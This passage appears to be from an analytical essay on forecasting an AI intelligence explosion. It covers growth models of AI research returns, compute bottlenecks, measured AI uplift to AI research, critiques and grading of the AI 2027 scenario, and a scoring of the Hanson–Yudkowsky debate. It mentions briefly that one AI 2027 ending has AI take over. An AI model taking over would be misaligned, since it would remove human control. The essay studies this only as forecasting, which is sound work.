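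If the model holds, steady growth in the past can show whether growth would accelerate after automation, but not how fast. Suppose technology has been growing at 30% a year and research input at 20%, so that *r* is 1.5. The exponents could be λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, or 0.3 and 0.2, and past growth would look the same. After automation, growth becomes unlimited after 1/(0.3 × (λ − β)) years, which is about 17 years in the first case and 33 in the second. The early stages wouldn't help much in telling the two cases apart, because technology first doubles after about 2.2 years in both, compared with 2.3 years if growth doesn't accelerate.

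### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have applied this model to AI software, where *A* usually means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* draws on areas such as computer chess and notes that detailed records of software progress over time are rare. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the available evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

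Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty was large, and the full range included values below and above 1.

They also made a second estimate, using OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of training improved at about 1.1. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it took roughly that share of research spending. Research input therefore grew at about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and *r* is 1.1/1.15, or just under 1.

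Both measures omit some of the research behind the progress, a flaw that recalls Engelbart's laboratory. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, and language models use ideas from computer vision. If research outside the labs grew more slowly than research inside them, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

The figure for progress is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole process of making a model, ranging from 3.5-fold to tenfold. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for input growth, these give an *r* between 1.1 and 2.0. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Automated researchers might be less able to speed that up, and Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could make them think an explosion less likely.

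They acknowledge that they are taking the Jones model "way beyond what has been empirically observed". Jones wrote it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, not for a research staff that grows a thousandfold. The model has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that a large enough staff would finish everything at once, even though real experiments take time. It also includes the number of researchers but not how clever they are. A newer model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is meant to fix this last defect. It separates advances that let a laboratory get more AI work from each chip from advances that let AI take over tasks only humans could do.

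### The dispute over computing power

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and software progress doesn't create more chips. Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research input and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises that input by only a third of a doubling. This divides every estimate of *r* by three, so 1.9 becomes about 0.6, and all the estimates fall below 1.

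The penalty could be larger or smaller, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which each input partly limits the other. With one plausible exponent, −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. If the two inputs start with equal weight, the limit is 2^(1/0.2), or 32. With an exponent of −1, it would be 2. A 30-fold speedup would still allow a decade of progress in four months, so a bottleneck of this kind needn't rule out a very fast takeoff.

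Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are strong complements, so a shortage of either holds back progress. The same data therefore support opposite answers to the title's question. Choosing between the models requires evidence on whether small experiments can predict what works in very large AI models. Ho and Whitfill suggest gathering this evidence directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they invent.

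In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) see the evidence as more favorable to an explosion. Starting from Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, which seems right. But the tenfold figure assumes that the main objection, that computing power would limit progress, is wrong, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

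### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Hanson wrote in 2013 that economics should guide forecasts of self-improving AI "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth". AI companies can now see some self-growth. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

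These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the field moves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that growing automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace as ideas get harder to find. In Jones's terms, *L* would be rising just fast enough to offset β. The review also notes that most of the evidence comes from researchers at companies with a reason to emphasize AI's contribution.

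Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring the feedback itself, meaning how much a gain in AI's abilities raises the productivity of AI research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The figure is lower if the engineers overestimate that help.

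They find that the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon, though it might not stay above it. If AI speeds up only one part of training a model, the other parts will eventually limit the overall speed. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at the rest of the economy's work, a possibility that neither Hanson's 1998 model nor Yudkowsky's allowed for.

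AI now helps substantially with AI research, but growth probably could not yet continue without more people and chips. Hanson's condition for setting economics aside has been only partly met, and an economic model is the best way to check it. The model's least well-measured inputs are ones the AI companies could supply. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

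## Judging AI scenarios by events so far

Figures on how much AI helps AI research test only one link in a forecast. Forecasters usually join it to many others in a scenario, a dated story of how events might unfold. Hanson never wrote a procedure for judging scenarios, but a reader can turn his rule into four steps:

1. Separate the story from the assumptions that drive it.
2. Ask where each assumption has worked before.
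3. Derive dated predictions on which rival assumptions differ.
4. Compare the results with a simple baseline, such as a continuation of the existing trend.

A prediction that all the rival views share can't help anyone choose between them. All three of Yudkowsky's versions of Moore's law, for instance, fitted the record up to 2008. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) includes a more useful kind of question. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The survey asked how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Two people who agree on when AI will reach that level can still answer very differently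 if they disagree about what happens next.

Comparing a scenario with the baseline limits the credit it gets for easy forecasts. If spending on chips has doubled every year for a decade, correctly predicting one more doubling is very weak evidence for a scenario.

### The assumptions behind *AI 2027*

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI that helps to build better AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded a small forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The nonprofit's *Our first project* gives the scenario's main dates: AI agents by 2026, complete automation of coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion late that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI takes over and another that is a utopia of sorts.

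Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Their forecasts would therefore not be refuted if 2027 passed without the events it describes.

The story depends on at least four assumptions. The first is that AI's ability to write software keeps improving at an accelerating rate. The second is that automated coding speeds up AI research as a whole. The third is that AI that is superhuman at research soon becomes superhuman at nearly everything else. The fourth is that the leading company stays several months ahead of its rivals throughout.

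Coding ability has the best record of the four. METR tracks it with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given success rate, such as 80%. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly regular pace. But the model behind the scenario also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

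That small change eventually has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 13.6 months, compared with 15 at a constant rate, and noise in a few measurements could easily hide the difference. After 50 months, the horizon has grown about a thousandfold at the constant rate but has reached infinity on the accelerating curve.

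The most detailed critique of the model came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) argued that the case for the superexponential curve was conceptually flawed, that the supposedly exponential alternative wasn't exponential, and that the projections left out important variables. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, checked the critique for errors before it was published. He had just released an updated model, which titotal thought fixed some of the problems but not most of them.

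Lifland defended the model as the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it let other people criticize and improve it. Some readers asked what titotal would have them use instead. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the quarrel to differing views on how closely a model must match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* is more sympathetic to the critique. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when running the code, because that part looked suspect.

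By Hanson's standard, titotal was right about the curve. People had checked the time-horizon trend to some extent, but not the extra bend in it, and the forecast depended heavily on that bend. When one reader removed the equivalent feature from the project's next model, published in December 2025, the predicted date for full automation of coding moved later, to 2042. Lifland was right, though, that decision-makers will use some model, and a published one is easier to correct than a private hunch.

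The forecasters' later revisions show how much freedom they had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. New data accounted for part of the move, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

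By August the forecasters had accepted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for prediction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of its model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

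This method depends less on the shape of the curve, but it needs a good estimate of present uplift, and nobody has one. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. If uplift starts at 1.04 and everything else stays the same, the wait would be about 45 months.

### How the scenario has fared

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's organization graded the predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the scenario's pace and finds most of the qualitative ones on schedule. Some of the results were:

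| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best mid-year score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June | by October |
| Leader's advantage over its closest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The forecasters used the 65% to lengthen the rest of the scenario's timeline. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32, so a takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the takeoff will follow the course they described and that only their timing was wrong. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

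Even for the time horizon, the grade was unclear. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the scenario's original graph, which contained an error.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. This figure is not quite comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had been too fast. The largest miss was on AI's prominence in people's minds, which a survey hadn't shown increasing, though the forecasters doubted they had chosen a good measure. They also found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026. Their estimate that China lagged by about six months looked right.

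It is harder to tell how much the scenario's own assumptions contributed to its successes. The February grading compares some results with a survey of other forecasters. The scenario did better than the survey on AI companies' combined revenue, which the survey underestimated by about half. It did worse on coding, where its SWE-bench forecast for the end of 2025 was 10.5 points too high and the survey's was 7 points too high (88%, when the actual score was 81%). But there is no score for a forecast that simply extended 2024 trends, which would be a fairer baseline for revenue and computing power.

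Nearly all these predictions concern the years before the takeoff, so checking them tests whether AI products, companies and chips develop roughly as described. The narrow lead counts against the assumption that one company will stay well ahead, and it fits Hanson's expectation that rivals would catch up quickly. A short lead could still matter, however, if progress became extremely fast.

The assumption about AI research scored badly at first. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that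 AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario.

This was a near test, and the forecasters' model did poorly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The forecasters kept the model and selected the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date was February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

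They were right to change their minds, but selecting the runs that fit an unexpected result doesn't test whether the model is sound. They had several ideas about what had gone wrong but came to no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating full superintelligence that year as the default.

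In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the feedback loop into links and asks which of them the new evidence tests. Better AI has supplied much more research labour than he expected, and that labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without exhausting the computing power available for experiments. He thinks this rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but not ones that would appear later. He therefore changed his view a lot on how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately on whether an explosion would follow.

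No one has yet tested whether AI that is superhuman at research will become superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually doubt this step because they think AI will need data from fields where collecting it is slow. METR's findings cover only AI research at one company, so they give these people no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration.

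### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky's own predictions have had longer to succeed or fail. In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn searched their collected debate for claims that could be checked against later events, and asked for each claim whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
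| What will come first? | Hand-coded AI | Emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more? | Algorithms | Computing power and knowledge | Hanson |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Mostly not | Yes | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes | No | Unclear |

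Cyc is a huge database of facts entered by hand, such as "Bob works as an engineer." Yudkowsky proposed replacing all its English words with random symbols to see what it could still do, and he expected the answer to be almost nothing. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, but today's leading systems don't need it.

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. From 2012 to 2020, researchers doubled the computing power they used for large training runs about every six months, and most of the best results depended on it. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI usually succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously.

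1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, and that Hanson's policy of relying on abstractions with a record of successful prediction "looks like a pretty good policy".

Several commenters disputed the verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky had won the question about sharing, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch. Merging two networks by averaging their weights usually works only if they started from the same partly trained network. Another argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. A third thought 1a3orn had read Hanson too generously. Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggested to this commenter that he expected AI to need custom engineering for each skill, which is nearly the opposite of what happened. If readers still disagree about who was right fifteen years later, the original predictions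 were probably too vague to be much of a test.

In the clearer results, Hanson did well when he reasoned as an economist and badly when he judged AI techniques directly, as with Cyc and emulations. For example, he expected AI designs to converge because new technologies usually start out varied and then settle on what works, and most AI developers did settle on one design, the transformer. This pattern roughly fits his rule, but there are few cases, one reader chose them, and none is a takeoff.

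Hanson's wrong forecast about brain emulation also deserves more weight than 1a3orn gave it. His argument that rivals would catch up within about a year assumed that there are few ways to emulate a brain. The leads among today's AI companies are small, which supports his conclusion, but they are small for different reasons.

Yudkowsky has acknowledged an error in his forecast, though he thinks it favours his side. In a written discussion in September 2021, he said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the view he had argued to Hanson. He has also said he told Hanson in 2008 that general designs would work across many fields, since humans design cars without a part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the debate for this argument and found only loosely related ones. Yudkowsky still held that an AI well above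 the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would almost certainly improve itself into a superintelligence, but he was less sure how far below that level the process might start.

Hanson's views also stayed largely the same. In a podcast debate in 2024, he said it was "not at all crazy" to think that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. He follows the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and he wanted a theory he had reason to believe before tracking anything else. He still expected the whole world to speed up together, because in the past the spread of new ideas mattered more than the ideas themselves. His opponent replied that ideas would spread instantly inside a single AI more capable than all of humanity. That reply assumes an AI that has already outgrown everyone else, and Hanson doubts that any project would get there alone.

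Hanson's measure, the share of jobs automated, would give little warning of the scenario in *AI 2027*, where AI transforms research at a few companies before it replaces most workers.

### Good forecasters and good theories

A record of accurate forecasts can be evidence about a forecaster or about a theory, and the two are easy to confuse. Hanson's fifty markets on next quarter's sales would show whether markets forecast sales well, but not why sales rise or whether the same markets could forecast the state of the industry in thirty years.

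Kokotajlo has a good personal forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and *Introducing AI 2027* says that four years later the account could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history. This success is a reason to take his judgment about AI seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for the particular growth curve in the 2025 model, which needs its own tests.

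Lifland has sometimes trusted his judgment over his model. In 2025 the model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws. In August 2026 he thought 2030 still looked more accurate than the model's date. By November he expected a superhuman researcher in 2027, which would make both dates too late.

Other people's forecasts moved in the same way. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague drifted towards FutureSearch's more cautious forecast during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" early the next year. Someone who trusted whichever forecaster the latest news favoured would have switched at least twice before any of the forecast AIs existed.

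Skill at short-range questions should carry over best where the same causes still operate. A person who forecasts revenue and test scores well probably understands how AI companies behave while humans run the research, but a takeoff would change who runs it. Questions like METR's are valuable because they test beliefs about that change. If AI comes to match the best human researchers and progress doesn't speed up threefold, everyone who confidently expected that speedup will have been wrong about takeoff, however good their other forecasts were.
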